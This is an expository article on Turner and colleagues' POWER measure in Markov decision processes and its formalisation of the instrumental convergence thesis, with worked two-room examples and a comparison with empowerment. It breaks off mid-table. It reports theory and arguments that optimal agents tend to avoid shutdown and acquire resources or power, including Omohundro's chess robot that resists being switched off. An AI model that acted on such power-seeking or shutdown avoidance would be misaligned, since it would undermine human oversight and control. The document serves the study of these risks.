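# POWER in Markov decision processes and what it shows about instrumental convergence

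## The instrumental convergence thesis and the Markov decision process

POWER is roughly the reward an agent could collect from a given state of its environment by behaving optimally, averaged over many goals it might have. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) defined it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, using a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice called the Markov decision process (MDP). They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, and in many cases to avoid shutdown. These theorems formalise part of the instrumental convergence thesis, an older and looser claim.

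The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as survival or acquiring resources, because these help achieve a wide range of final goals. A final goal is one an agent has for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is one it has only because reaching it helps with something else.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, illustrated the argument with a chess-playing robot. He counted as intelligent any system that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whatever the goal or the engineering. A robot that is off plays no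 more chess, so letting someone switch it off scores very low by the robot's only standard, and it will act to prevent this even though nobody gave it a wish to live. He argued that such systems will also seek resources, since more space, time, matter and free energy help with almost every goal. They will guard their utility function, the formula by which they rank outcomes, because a system that comes to maximise something else will do badly by its present goal. He allowed some odd exceptions, such as an agent in a conflict that might gain from acquiring a taste for costly retribution, if its opponents can see the change and it deters them.

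The usual wording of the thesis comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue several instrumental values, because attaining them would raise an agent's chance of realising its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom discussed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological pull. His example was filing taxes, which is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies, though people wouldn't normally be said to have a drive to do it.

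The second "wide range" in Bostrom's wording, the one about situations, matters as much as the first. Bostrom himself notes that a software agent that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. He adds that an agent without the technology to turn raw matter into something useful may not find more matter worth acquiring, and that a latecomer may find that its rivals have already taken everything within reach. His thesis is therefore that most goals in many settings favour power, not that all goals in all settings do, and he offered no way to count the goals or the settings.

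### Why a formal version was wanted

Critics thought this line of reasoning projected human instincts onto machines. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 opinion piece in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people connect intelligence with a will to dominate because the two went together in the history of primates. In their view, animals have a survival instinct because natural selection gave them one. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they did not need to develop that instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Zador and LeCun pointed to orangutans and elephants as evidence that the urge to dominate correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), had already complained that such scenarios project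 "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

Much of this criticism doesn't apply to Bostrom's argument. He opened his paper with a warning against reading human motives into machines. His companion claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which is very close to the critics' premise. The chess robot has no survival instinct either. A machine without an evolved urge to survive could still protect itself as a means to its goal.

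But this reply does not address the critics' point that people choose the goals of the machines they build. Even if "almost any" goal would favour power, we learn little about the goal they will choose unless someone specifies which set of goals "almost any" refers to and how those goals are counted. The informal argument also gives little support for the step from "more resources would help" to "the agent will seek them". Whether that step is sound depends on what the agent must give up to get the resources and what else it could do with its time.

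Turner and colleagues entered this dispute with a formal model of the thesis, different from the one Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had built in 2016. They replaced the "highly intelligent agent" with an optimal policy, one that does as well as any behaviour can under its reward function. They read "tends to" as "is optimal for most reward functions". Both replacements are debatable, especially the first, since real agents are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible. The replacements turn the thesis into a question with a definite answer: for how many reward functions is a given action optimal in a given environment?

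### Markov decision processes

An MDP describes an agent that acts in steps. It has a finite set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a finite set of actions. A transition function T gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward function R assigns a number to each state, which the agent collects whenever it is there.

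The reward function represents the final goal, which narrows the meaning of "goal". A reward function of this kind can express "be in the kitchen as much as possible", but it cannot express "visit the kitchen exactly once" unless each state also records whether the visit has happened.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Turner and colleagues consider only policies that always take the same action in the same state, and they lose nothing by it, because every reward function has at least one optimal policy of this simple kind. To compare policies one needs a way to add up reward over time, and the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, supplies it. Reward one step later counts γ times as much, reward two steps later γ² times as much, and so on. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and onward, its discounted reward is

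R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The value of a policy from a given state is this sum, or the expected sum if transitions involve chance. A policy that earns a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when γ is ½ and 100 when γ is 0.99. The agent considers little beyond the immediate future when γ is near 0 and becomes farsighted as γ approaches 1. The optimal value of a state under a given reward function is the largest value any policy achieves from that state.

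In textbook problems, the reward function and the discount rate γ are usually fixed along with the rest of the MDP, and the task is to find the best policy. Turner and colleagues start from what they call a rewardless MDP, which has states, actions and transitions but no reward function. They then hold the dynamics fixed and vary the reward function and γ. This fits the instrumental convergence thesis, which is about many possible goals in one world. It also gives Bostrom's "situations" a precise counterpart, since a different situation is a different set of states and transitions.

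### The two-room example

The authors illustrate their definitions on a small environment with eight states, which reappears throughout their paper. With plain names in place of their symbols, it looks like this:

| State | Where the agent can go next |
|---|---|
| Start | L0, R0 or Off |
| Off | Off only |
| L0 | L1 or L2 |
| L1 | L1 or L2 |
| L2 | L1 only |
| R0 | R1 or R2 |
| R1 | R1 or R2 |
| R2 | R2 or R1 |

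From Start, the agent can go left into a room of three states (L0, L1 and L2), go right into a room of three states (R0, R1 and R2), or go to Off. The agent cannot return to Start. Every move always succeeds, which keeps the arithmetic simple, though the theorems also cover environments where moves have random outcomes. Off is a terminal state, meaning that every action there leads back to it, and it can represent shutdown or destruction.

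The two rooms differ only in where the agent can stay put. In the right room it can stay in either R1 or R2. In the left room it can stay in L1, but from L2 it has to go back to L1 on the next step.

### Visit distributions

To describe what an agent can do from a given state, it is better to record where each policy takes the agent than to list the policies themselves. The list is long and full of duplicates. With three actions and eight states, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 policies, and most of the differences between them concern states the agent never reaches.

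The visit distribution of a policy, from a given starting state, is a list with one entry per state. Each entry is a discounted count of visits: a visit now counts 1, a visit one step later counts γ, a visit two steps later γ². Where there is chance, the entry adds up discounted probabilities of being in the state. An agent that stays in L1 forever has the entry 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) for L1 and zeros elsewhere. One that alternates between L1 and L2 is in L1 at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, which gives L1 the entry 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²), and L2, always one step behind, gets γ/(1 − γ²). These are all the visit distributions available from Off, L1 and R1:

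| From | Behaviour | Discounted visits | When γ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Stay | Off: 1/(1 − γ) | Off 2 |
| L1 | Stay | L1: 1/(1 − γ) | L1 2 |
| L1 | Alternate with L2 | L1: 1/(1 − γ²); L2: γ/(1 − γ²) | L1 4/3, L2 2/3 |
| R1 | Stay | R1: 1/(1 − γ) | R1 2 |
| R1 | Alternate with R2 | R1: 1/(1 − γ²); R2: γ/(1 − γ²) | R1 4/3, R2 2/3 |
| R1 | Move to R2 and stay | R1: 1; R2: γ/(1 − γ) | R1 1, R2 1 |

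The entries in each row sum to 1/(1 − γ), so policies differ only in how they divide this total among the states.

If the visit distribution is written as a vector **f** and the rewards of the eight states as a vector **r**, the value of the policy is **f** · **r**, the sum of each state's discounted visits times its reward. This is the same discounted sum as before, grouped by state instead of by time. Suppose the reward is 0.6 at R1 and 0.9 at R2, and γ is ½. Starting from R1, staying has value 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, alternating between R1 and R2 has value 4/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.9 = 1.4, and moving to R2 and staying there has value 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. The optimal value of R1 under these rewards is 1.5.

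The product separates the facts about the environment, which are all in **f**, from the facts about the goal, which are all in **r**. The informal debate mixed the two. A state's set of visit distributions is thus an exact version of "the options the agent has there", and one can compare two states by comparing their sets before specifying the agent's goal. From Start, the 6,561 policies produce only eleven distinct visit distributions: one that goes to Off, four that go left and six that go right.

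As γ approaches 1, the total 1/(1 − γ) grows without limit. Multiplying by 1 − γ keeps the values finite and, in the limit, gives the long-run average reward per step. This average depends only on the states where the agent keeps spending its time, not on rewards it collects only on the way, such as those of L0 and R0.

### Dominated options

Some of these options are not uniquely best under any reward function. One is to start from R1 and alternate forever between R1 and R2. If R1 has a higher reward than R2, staying in R1 is better. If R2 has the higher reward, moving to R2 and staying there is better. If the rewards are equal, all three behaviours are equally good.

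The visit distributions give a short proof. When γ is ½, alternating yields 4/3 visits to R1 and 2/3 to R2, which is one third of the "stay" row plus two thirds of the "move" row. For other discount rates, the respective weights are γ/(1 + γ) and 1/(1 + γ). Because value is the product of visits and rewards, the value of alternating is the same weighted average of the other two values, whatever the rewards are. It therefore cannot exceed both of them. With the rewards above, the value of alternating is 1.4, which falls between 1.2 and 1.5.

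Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution non-dominated if, for some reward function and some discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, it does strictly better than every other distribution available from the same state. The rest are dominated, and the proofs can often ignore them because some other distribution always does at least as well.

In the left room, by contrast, alternating between L1 and L2 is non-dominated from L1, because the agent cannot stay in L2. If L2 has reward 1 and L1 has reward 0, alternating is optimal and gives a discounted return of 2/3 at γ = ½. If R2 has reward 1 and R1 has reward 0, an agent in R1 gets a return of 1 by moving to R2 and staying there. Only five of the eleven visit distributions from Start are non-dominated: the one that goes to Off and two in each room. The rooms are equal by that count, but the right room has an advantage because the agent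 can stay in R2 indefinitely, whereas it can be in L2 only every other step.

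## POWER: the definition, its values in an example and its difference from empowerment

Turner and colleagues start from one of several philosophical views of power, which they call the dispositional view. It defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money is power in this sense because it helps with many goals. A person who is tied up has little power because they can pursue hardly any of their goals. An agent with this ability is powerful even if it never uses it.

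The idea of testing this ability on arbitrary goals came out of earlier work on side effects. Turner said on the podcast AXRP that he had been looking for a way to let a robot do a task without wrecking other things on the way. His method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals, which in the first experiments were randomly generated reward functions. In one experiment, the agent could reach its target quickly by shoving a box into a corner, where it would stay permanently, or take a slightly longer path around the box. Although nobody had told the agent anything about boxes, the penalty favoured the longer path.

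Turner said that when he wrote this up he had no formal account of why preserving the ability to pursue random goals should preserve the ability to pursue the goals people care about. Informally, an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to increase or decrease together: a dead agent can't pursue any goal, and a faster one can probably pursue most of them better. He wrote the paper on POWER to find out what about the structure of the world makes this so.

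### Average optimal value

The optimal value of a state measures how well an agent starting there can do by one particular goal. To cover a range of goals, Turner and colleagues take a probability distribution over reward functions and average:

average optimal value of s = E[V*(s, γ)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of state s under a reward function R, and E is the average over the possible R. The rewards must stay within fixed bounds so that the average exists.

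To calculate POWER, one finds the best policy and its value for each reward function separately, and only then averages the values. This assumes an agent that knows its goal and pursues it perfectly. If one instead fixed a single policy in advance and averaged its value over many reward functions, every policy would get the same score from every state under IID reward, because a visit to any state is worth the same on average. Under IID reward, all the differences in POWER between states therefore come from the agent's freedom to fit its behaviour to its goal.

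For the two-room example, suppose each of the eight states gets a reward drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 1]. One draw has mean 1/2. The larger of two draws has mean 2/3, because the chance that both fall below x is x², and 1 minus the integral of x² from 0 to 1 is 2/3. In general, the largest of n draws has mean n/(n + 1).

Average optimal value ranks Off below L1 and L1 below R1 for every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, as one would hope. But it has two defects as a measure of power.

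It includes the reward of the state the agent is already in, and the agent has no control over that. L0 and L1 show the problem. From either of them, the agent's next state is L1 or L2, so it has exactly the same choices in both. Now change the distribution so that L0 always has reward 1 while the other rewards stay uniform. The average optimal value of L0 is then 1/2 higher than that of L1, although an agent in L0 can do nothing that an agent in L1 can't. (With IID reward this defect is harmless for comparisons, since it adds the same amount to every state.)

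Average optimal value also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, as does the total of discounted visits. The values of Off, L1 and R1 are 5, 5.8 and 6.5 when γ = 0.9, and 50, 58.3 and 66.5 when γ = 0.99. The agent has the same options in both cases, and most of the increase comes from counting more of the future. In the limit, the case of most interest for farsighted agents, the states have no finite values to compare.

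### The POWER formula

POWER corrects both defects:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes only the reward for being in s at the start. If the agent later returns to s or stays there, the reward counts, because the agent's actions have by then influenced where it is.

The discounted visits after the initial one add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor (1 − γ)/γ in front scales their total to 1. POWER is thus a weighted average of future rewards under the best policy, averaged again over reward functions. The next step has weight 1 − γ, the one after it (1 − γ)γ, then (1 − γ)γ², and so on. If every state always had reward 0.3, every state would have POWER 0.3, whatever the discount rate.

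Turner and colleagues also prove that POWER equals (1 − γ) times the value from the next state under the best policy for each reward function, averaged over reward functions. Two states therefore always have equal POWER if the agent can move from them to the same next states with the same probabilities. L0 and L1 have equal POWER under any distribution over reward functions, as do R0, R1 and R2.

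Working out the three main values takes a few lines each. Write r for the reward of the state in question.

From Off, the agent can only stay, so its optimal value is r/(1 − γ). Subtracting r leaves γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives r. The average of r is 1/2, so POWER(Off) = 1/2 for every γ.

From R1, the agent can be in the better of R1 and R2 on the next step and stay there forever. Its future reward is the larger of two draws at every step, so POWER(R1) = 2/3, again for every γ.

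L1 takes slightly more work. Let a be the reward of L1 and b the reward of L2. If a is larger, the agent should stay in L1. If b is larger, it should alternate between the two, since it can't stay in L2. Now group the future into pairs of steps. On the first step of each pair, the agent is in whichever of the two states has the higher reward. On the second, it is in L1 in either case: it has stayed there by choice, or it has just been forced back from L2. The first steps of the pairs together have weight 1/(1 + γ) and the second steps γ/(1 + γ), so the normalised future reward is

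(max(a, b) + γa)/(1 + γ)

The average of max(a, b) is 2/3 and the average of a is 1/2, which gives

POWER(L1) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

At γ = 0.9 this is (0.667 + 0.45)/1.9, or about 0.588. L1's POWER is a weighted average of Off's and R1's, so it lies between them. The agent can choose between two states on every other step, as it would in the right room, and has no more choice than in Off on the steps in between. This restriction reduces the reward the agent can collect only when L2 is the better state, which is true for about half of all reward functions.

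L2 is a little worse than L1, because from L2 the agent has to spend the next step in L1 before it has any choice.

| State | γ near 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| L2 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.579 | 0.583 |
| L0, L1 | 0.667 | 0.611 | 0.588 | 0.583 |
| R0, R1, R2 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

For a very short-sighted agent, L1 is as good as R1, because the agent cares only about the next step and can choose between two states for that step in either room. The left room's disadvantage appears only as later steps gain weight.

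These values are meaningful only relative to a distribution of rewards and its scale. If every reward were ten times as large, every POWER value would be too. Scale also matters within a distribution because POWER is a mean, so a reward function with large differences in reward between states affects it more than one with small differences.

### Formal properties

POWER is continuous in the discount rate γ, including at 0 and 1, where it is defined as a limit. Turner and colleagues prove the stronger property of Lipschitz continuity. For a given environment and distribution, there is a constant K such that changing γ by some amount changes POWER by at most K times that amount. The proof uses the fact that each entry of a visit distribution, once multiplied by 1 − γ, is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and the slope of this ratio is bounded. Because POWER is continuous, a strict inequality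 in POWER at γ = 1, where the calculations are often easiest, also holds for all discount rates close enough to 1, though how close they must be depends on the environment.

A state's POWER is at most the average, over reward functions, of the highest reward found anywhere in the environment, since no policy can do better than collect that reward at every step. A state reaches this maximum if the agent can go from it to any state in one step and then stay there. With eight states and uniform IID reward, the maximum is the mean of the largest of eight draws, 8/9 or about 0.89. No state in the two-room example reaches it. Start comes closest, with a POWER of about 0.81 for a very farsighted agent. Such an agent can settle in Off, R1, R2 or L1, and the best of four draws averages 0.8. The option of alternating between states in the left room adds the small remainder.

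The most informative of these properties concerns moves the agent can undo. Suppose the agent can move between s and s′ in either direction, in one step and with certainty, and all rewards lie between b and c. Then the POWER of s and the POWER of s′ differ by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). This is because an agent in s′ can always move to s, receive at least b there, and continue from s. So the POWER of s′ is at least (1 − γ)b + γ · POWER(s), and the same holds with the two states exchanged. Since POWER can't exceed c, the bound follows.

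L1 and L2 are such a pair. At γ = 0.9 the bound allows a difference of 0.1, and the actual difference is about 0.009. If a path of k reversible moves of this kind connects two states, their POWER differs by at most k times the bound, which still approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. So for a sufficiently farsighted agent, POWER can differ greatly only between states that no such path connects. In the example, the agent can't return to Start after entering either room, but it can reverse its moves inside the left room.

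### POWER-seeking actions

At a given state and discount rate, one action seeks more POWER than another if the average POWER of the states it leads to is at least as high. The definition is comparative, and Turner and colleagues give no threshold above which an action counts as power-seeking in itself.

The two-room example shows why defining POWER-seeking as gaining POWER would work badly. A farsighted agent at Start has a POWER of about 0.81, and every first move lowers it, so no first move would count as POWER-seeking. Going right lowers it to 0.667, going left to about 0.583 and going to Off to 0.5. The definition instead compares how much POWER the agent has after each move, so going right seeks more POWER than going left, and going left seeks more than going to Off.

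When an action's result is uncertain, we average POWER over the possible results. Suppose Start has a fourth action that flips a coin and takes the agent to R0 on heads and to Off on tails. The average POWER of its results is 0.583, halfway between 0.667 and 0.5. At γ = 0.9, going left has 0.588, so it seeks slightly more POWER than the coin flip, even though the coin flip leads to a more powerful state half the time. The wording is slightly awkward for ties, because the comparison is "at least as high" and so two actions with equal averages each seek more POWER than the other.

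The definition does not refer to what the agent wants or intends. A POWER-seeking action may serve the agent's goal well or badly, and it need not look like a grab for influence. Turner and AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, discussed an environment in which an agent stands beside a conveyor belt carrying sushi. The sushi will fall off the end if the agent does nothing, and the agent gets no reward either way. Turner thought a policy of maximising, or merely maintaining, power would stop the sushi from falling, since intact sushi leaves more possibilities open. The environment was designed to detect this sort of interference, which people may not want.

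In the same conversation, Turner proposed "greedy power maximization" as a default policy for simple environments where the main worry is that a robot will break things or permanently lose options. In a room with a box and a corner, a robot following this policy would go around the box. Filan objected that in the real world the same policy would mean gathering generally useful resources, which is far from inaction. Turner agreed that one wouldn't want it as a default there. Maximizing the same formal quantity can make a robot careful or acquisitive, because the way to keep options open depends on the environment.

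The comparison also depends on the reward distribution. If the distribution is certain to reward only Off, Off has the most POWER of any state.

### Empowerment

In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) described a single-number measure of an organism's options that predates POWER. They and others call it empowerment. It measures how much information an organism can put into its environment through its actions and then detect with its own sensors. They summarised it as the options "available and visible to the organism".

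Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, motivate empowerment with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would say it is better to own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they don't decide this by comparing possible lives with and without one. The same goes for being rich, healthy and free. Salge et al. think these are all ways of being prepared. An animal can't calculate what each situation will mean for its survival and offspring, so a general preference for being prepared could stand in for that calculation. They present this as a hypothesis about evolution and say the evidence isn't conclusive.

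The formal definition comes from information theory. Let an agent choose a sequence of n actions at random, according to some probabilities, and carry it out. An observer then learns the sequence. The mutual information between the actions and the result is the number of bits by which this knowledge reduces, on average, the observer's uncertainty about what the agent's sensors will register at the end. It is zero if the actions make no difference. Empowerment is the largest mutual information that any choice of probabilities can produce:

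n-step empowerment of s = max over p of I(n actions; sensor state at the end | start in s)

Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel, such as a telephone line. Here the actions are the message sent, and the later sensor readings are the message received. Two buttons that reliably lead to two different rooms give an agent 1 bit of empowerment. If each button leads to the wrong room one time in ten, empowerment drops to about 0.53 bits, and if each leads to a random room, it is zero. The probabilities p are used only to calculate empowerment. An agent that tries to reach highly empowered states doesn't choose its actions at random according to p.

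When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor states the agent can bring about after n steps. In a maze, that number is how many squares the agent could be standing on after n steps.

Death scores low on both empowerment and POWER. Salge and colleagues treat an empowerment of zero as equivalent to the agent's death, and note that a drive to maximise empowerment brings an aversion to dying. In the two-room example, Off has an empowerment of zero for every n, because the agent can be in only one state, and it also has the lowest POWER.

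POWER differs between L1 and R1, although their empowerment is the same. From L1, the agent can choose to be in either L1 or L2 after any number of steps, and from R1 it can choose to be in either R1 or R2. Both L1 and R1 therefore have an empowerment of exactly 1 bit for every n. POWER is higher at R1 because an agent in the right room can stay in either state. This doesn't affect n-step empowerment, which depends only on where the agent can be after n steps.

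### The cases where empowerment gives odd verdicts

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues compare the two measures and argue that empowerment has several faults as a measure of control over the future. One is that it depends on a number of steps n that someone must choose, while MDPs already have a discount rate to weigh the near and distant future.

In one of their environments, empowerment takes one value when n is even and another when n is odd, so it has no limit as n grows. The same happens in a simple environment with a hub and two side rooms, where the agent must go straight back to the hub from either room. Starting from the hub, the agent can be in either side room after an odd number of steps, which gives 1 bit of empowerment. After an even number, it is always in the hub, which gives 0 bits. There is no good reason to treat one of these values as the agent's real degree of control.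 POWER does not have this problem. For uniform IID reward, the hub's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), the same as that of L1, and it approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

The other comparison is between two environments that have the same empowerment for every n, although one clearly offers more control. In both, the agent passes through one of several intermediate states and then reaches one of several later states. In the first environment, the choice of intermediate state restricts which later states the agent can reach. In the second, the agent can choose the two states independently. Suppose one intermediate state and one later state each have reward 1, and they lie on different branches in the first environment. The agent can collect both rewards in the second environment but only one in the first.

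In a version with two states in each row, the agent stays in the later state forever once it gets there. Two states are possible after one step, and two after any larger number of steps, in either environment, so empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon in both. With uniform IID reward and γ = ½, the starting state has a POWER of about 0.617 if the first choice fixes the second, and 0.667 if the choices are independent. Turner and colleagues prove that the environment with independent choices gives strictly more POWER for any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, provided the rewards are IID draws from a continuous bounded distribution.

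They concede that empowerment can be repaired by measuring the capacity between the agent's actions and the whole sequence of states that follows, instead of only the last state. In the small version just described, there are two possible sequences when the first choice fixes the second and four when it doesn't, so the repaired measure gives 1 bit and 2 bits. It also distinguishes the two rooms. Over three steps, the agent can produce five different sequences from L1, because it can never be in L2 twice in a row, and eight from R1.

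*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) still uses the basic definition of empowerment, which is based on the state at the end, and mentions sequences of states as a possible generalisation. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) correct the definition in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* by using the capacity for whole sequences and letting the agent react to what it sees on the way. They then ask how this version relates to the ability to attain goals.

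The repaired measure can be high even when a person can reach none of their goals. In their example, a robot decides which of a person's controls will work. It can enable either a board of seven switches that are irrelevant to the person's goals or the moves that lead to four possible goals. Over three steps, the switches allow 8³ = 512 distinguishable sequences, or 9 bits, since at each step the person can flip one of seven switches or none. The useful controls allow only 13 sequences, about 3.7 bits, because the person reaches one of four goals at one of three steps, or reaches none. The repaired measure is therefore much higher for the switches, even though they leave all four goals out of reach and the other controls let the person attain any of the four with certainty. Adding more switches or steps can make this gap arbitrarily large. The example is artificial, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues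 give an everyday reason to take it seriously. People care whether a room is clean and not about the position of each speck of dust, so most of the influence they can have in a rich environment has no bearing on their goals.

They also simulated 1,000 random environments without any such trap, each with 50 states. In each state, eight actions led with random probabilities to five outcomes, all of them possible goals. Besides empowerment, they computed a score that rises with the average chance of attaining a goal when the agent takes the best action for it. In this one-step setting, that chance is exactly POWER at γ = 0 for a distribution that places a reward of 1 on one of the five outcomes at random, so the simulation compares empowerment with a simple case of POWER. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.58, meaning the two scores put roughly 79 of every 100 pairs of states in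 the same order. This agreement is substantial, but the conditions favoured it because no outcome was irrelevant to the possible goals. It would probably be weaker in a more realistic environment.

How strongly the toggle board favours POWER depends on the reward distribution. If reward were IID over all states, each setting of the switches would have its own reward, and the board would have a lot of POWER too. Irrelevant switches add no POWER only if the chosen distribution gives them no effect on reward, so someone has to decide which differences between states could matter. Empowerment doesn't require that decision, and Salge and colleagues count this as a strength because their measure is meant to need no goal or external reward. They also acknowledge the drawback that an agent maximising empowerment won't seek out a desired state that happens to have low empowerment.

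Empowerment also depends on perception, since influence that an agent can't sense adds nothing to it. POWER doesn't need to account for this because it is defined in MDPs where the agent always knows which state it is in. Although Turner and colleagues list faults in empowerment, they conclude only that they believe POWER is better suited to MDPs because it is built from optimal value. That is a good reason for a theory about what optimal policies do, since the same visit distributions determine both a state's POWER and which actions are optimal. It doesn't make POWER the better measure for an organism or a robot that has no given set of goals and sees only part of its surroundings.

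### POWER for bounded agents

POWER assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every goal, which can give strange results. For someone reading a lottery advertisement, one possible policy is to buy the winning ticket. An optimal agent would follow that policy, so the reader's POWER includes the prize. But we wouldn't normally say that the reader has the power to win the lottery, because they don't know which ticket to buy.

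Turner and colleagues make the point with an environment in which the agent has 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions, a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. From the starting state, half of the actions lead to state A and half to state B. From A, half lead to A1 and half to A2. From B, one action leads to B1, one to B2, and all the others to B3. The agent stays in whichever of these five final states it reaches.

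In theory, B is the better state because three final states can be reached from it and only two from A. An agent that starts with no knowledge and learns by trying random actions will soon discover how to reach A, B, A1, A2 and B3. It will almost certainly never discover B1 or B2, because it would have to find one action among too many to search. This agent therefore knows how to reach only B3 from B, but can choose between A1 and A2 from A.

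To capture this, they replace the optimal policy with a function called pol. Given a reward function and a discount rate, pol returns the policy the agent would actually follow, which is roughly the best one it knows. POWER for the bounded agent is then the normalised value that this policy achieves from the next state, averaged over reward functions:

POWER^pol(s, γ) = E[(1 − γ) · V(s′, γ)], where V is the value under pol(R, γ)

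The agent reaches the state s′ by following that policy for one step, and the average also covers any randomness in that step. At γ = 1, the quantity is defined as the limit as γ approaches 1. If pol always returns an optimal policy, this quantity is ordinary POWER.

With uniform IID reward and γ approaching 1, only the final state matters, and the values are easy to find from the means of the largest of n draws:

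| What the agent knows | At the starting state | At A | At B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except how to reach B1 and B2 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

An agent that acts at random behaves the same way whatever its goal, so all of its states have the same POWER as Off, however many exits they have. Once the agent has learned what it realistically can, A is worth more to it than B, and moving to A seeks more POWER in the bounded sense. For an agent with full knowledge, B is worth more than A. The environment and the reward functions are the same in all three rows.

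A bounded agent can therefore gain power in two ways. It can move to a state where its present skills let it achieve more, or it can stay where it is and get better at finding policies. Ordinary POWER covers only the first, because it assumes the agent already acts optimally. To say that a real system is seeking power in the bounded sense, one has to know something about pol, which describes what the system would do if it had other goals. Ordinary POWER requires only the environment, the discount rate and a distribution over rewards. Turner and colleagues define the bounded version and work through this example, but their paper's theorems are about ordinary POWER.

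## Optimality probability, and why the option with more POWER is not always optimal

The instrumental convergence thesis goes from the claim that something would help with many goals to the claim that agents with many different goals will pursue it. POWER concerns the first claim. It is high in states where an agent could do well at many goals, but it doesn't measure how many of those goals would lead an agent to those states. For the second claim, Turner and colleagues use a separate quantity, optimality probability.

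### The definition

Take an environment, a discount rate γ and a distribution over reward functions. The optimality probability of an action a in a state s is

P(s, a, γ) = the probability that an optimal policy for R takes a in s

where R is a reward function drawn from the distribution. The definition for a set F of visit distributions from s is similar. P(F, γ) is the probability that some member of F has the highest value **f** · **r** of all the visit distributions available from s. The optimality probability of going right from Start is therefore that of the six visit distributions that go right.

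If the distribution represents an observer's beliefs about what the agent wants, the optimality probability is how strongly the observer should expect an optimal agent to take the action. Unlike POWER, it doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, because rescaling them doesn't change which policy is best for each reward function.

Optimality probabilities can add up to more than 1 if options tie. For example, if all states had the same reward, every action would be optimal. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves that two different visit distributions tie with probability zero when the distribution over reward functions is continuous, so the probabilities of the visit distributions from a state sum to 1. Dominated visit distributions, such as the one from alternating between R1 and R2, have probability zero. Under IID reward from a continuous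 bounded distribution, every non-dominated visit distribution has positive probability at any discount rate below 1, so going to Off is always best for some reward functions.

At γ = 1, optimality probability is defined as a limit as γ approaches 1, as POWER is. Turner and colleagues note that this differs slightly from the probability of having the highest average reward, because two behaviours can have the same long-run average but collect different rewards on the way. For example, an agent in L0 can go straight to L1 and stay, or pass through L2 first. Both routes have the same long-run average, but one is better at every γ below 1 unless L1 and L2 have equal rewards. Both require going left from Start, so this difference doesn't affect the first move.

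### The first move in the two-room example

Suppose again that rewards are IID and uniform on [0, 1]. If an agent at Start is very short-sighted, only the reward of the next state affects its choice. That state is L0, R0 or Off, so each first move has an optimality probability of 1/3.

A very farsighted agent compares long-run average rewards. It can get the reward of Off, L1, R1 or R2 at every step, or the average of the rewards of L1 and L2. The following calculation uses only the definition from Turner and colleagues' paper, but does not appear in the paper.

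Each of the five states Off, L1, L2, R1 and R2 has a 1/5 chance of having the highest reward among them. If that state is Off, L1, R1 or R2, the agent goes there and stays. If it is L2, the agent can't stay, so it must either alternate between L2 and L1 or stay in another state.

Let a be the reward of L1 and b the reward of L2. Alternating is best when b is larger than a and the rewards of Off, R1 and R2 are all below (a + b)/2. For given a and b, those three rewards are all below that average with probability ((a + b)/2)³. The mean of (a + b)³ is 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/2, so this probability averages 3/16. By symmetry, half of that comes from cases where b is larger than a, so alternating is optimal with probability 3/32.

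L2 has the highest reward with probability 1/5, which leaves 1/5 − 3/32 = 17/160 for the cases where alternating isn't good enough. In those cases the agent never stays in L1, because alternating with a better state beats staying there. It goes to Off, R1 or R2, each with probability 17/480. Adding everything up gives:

| First move | Where the probability comes from | Optimality probability | POWER after the move |
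|---|---|---|---|
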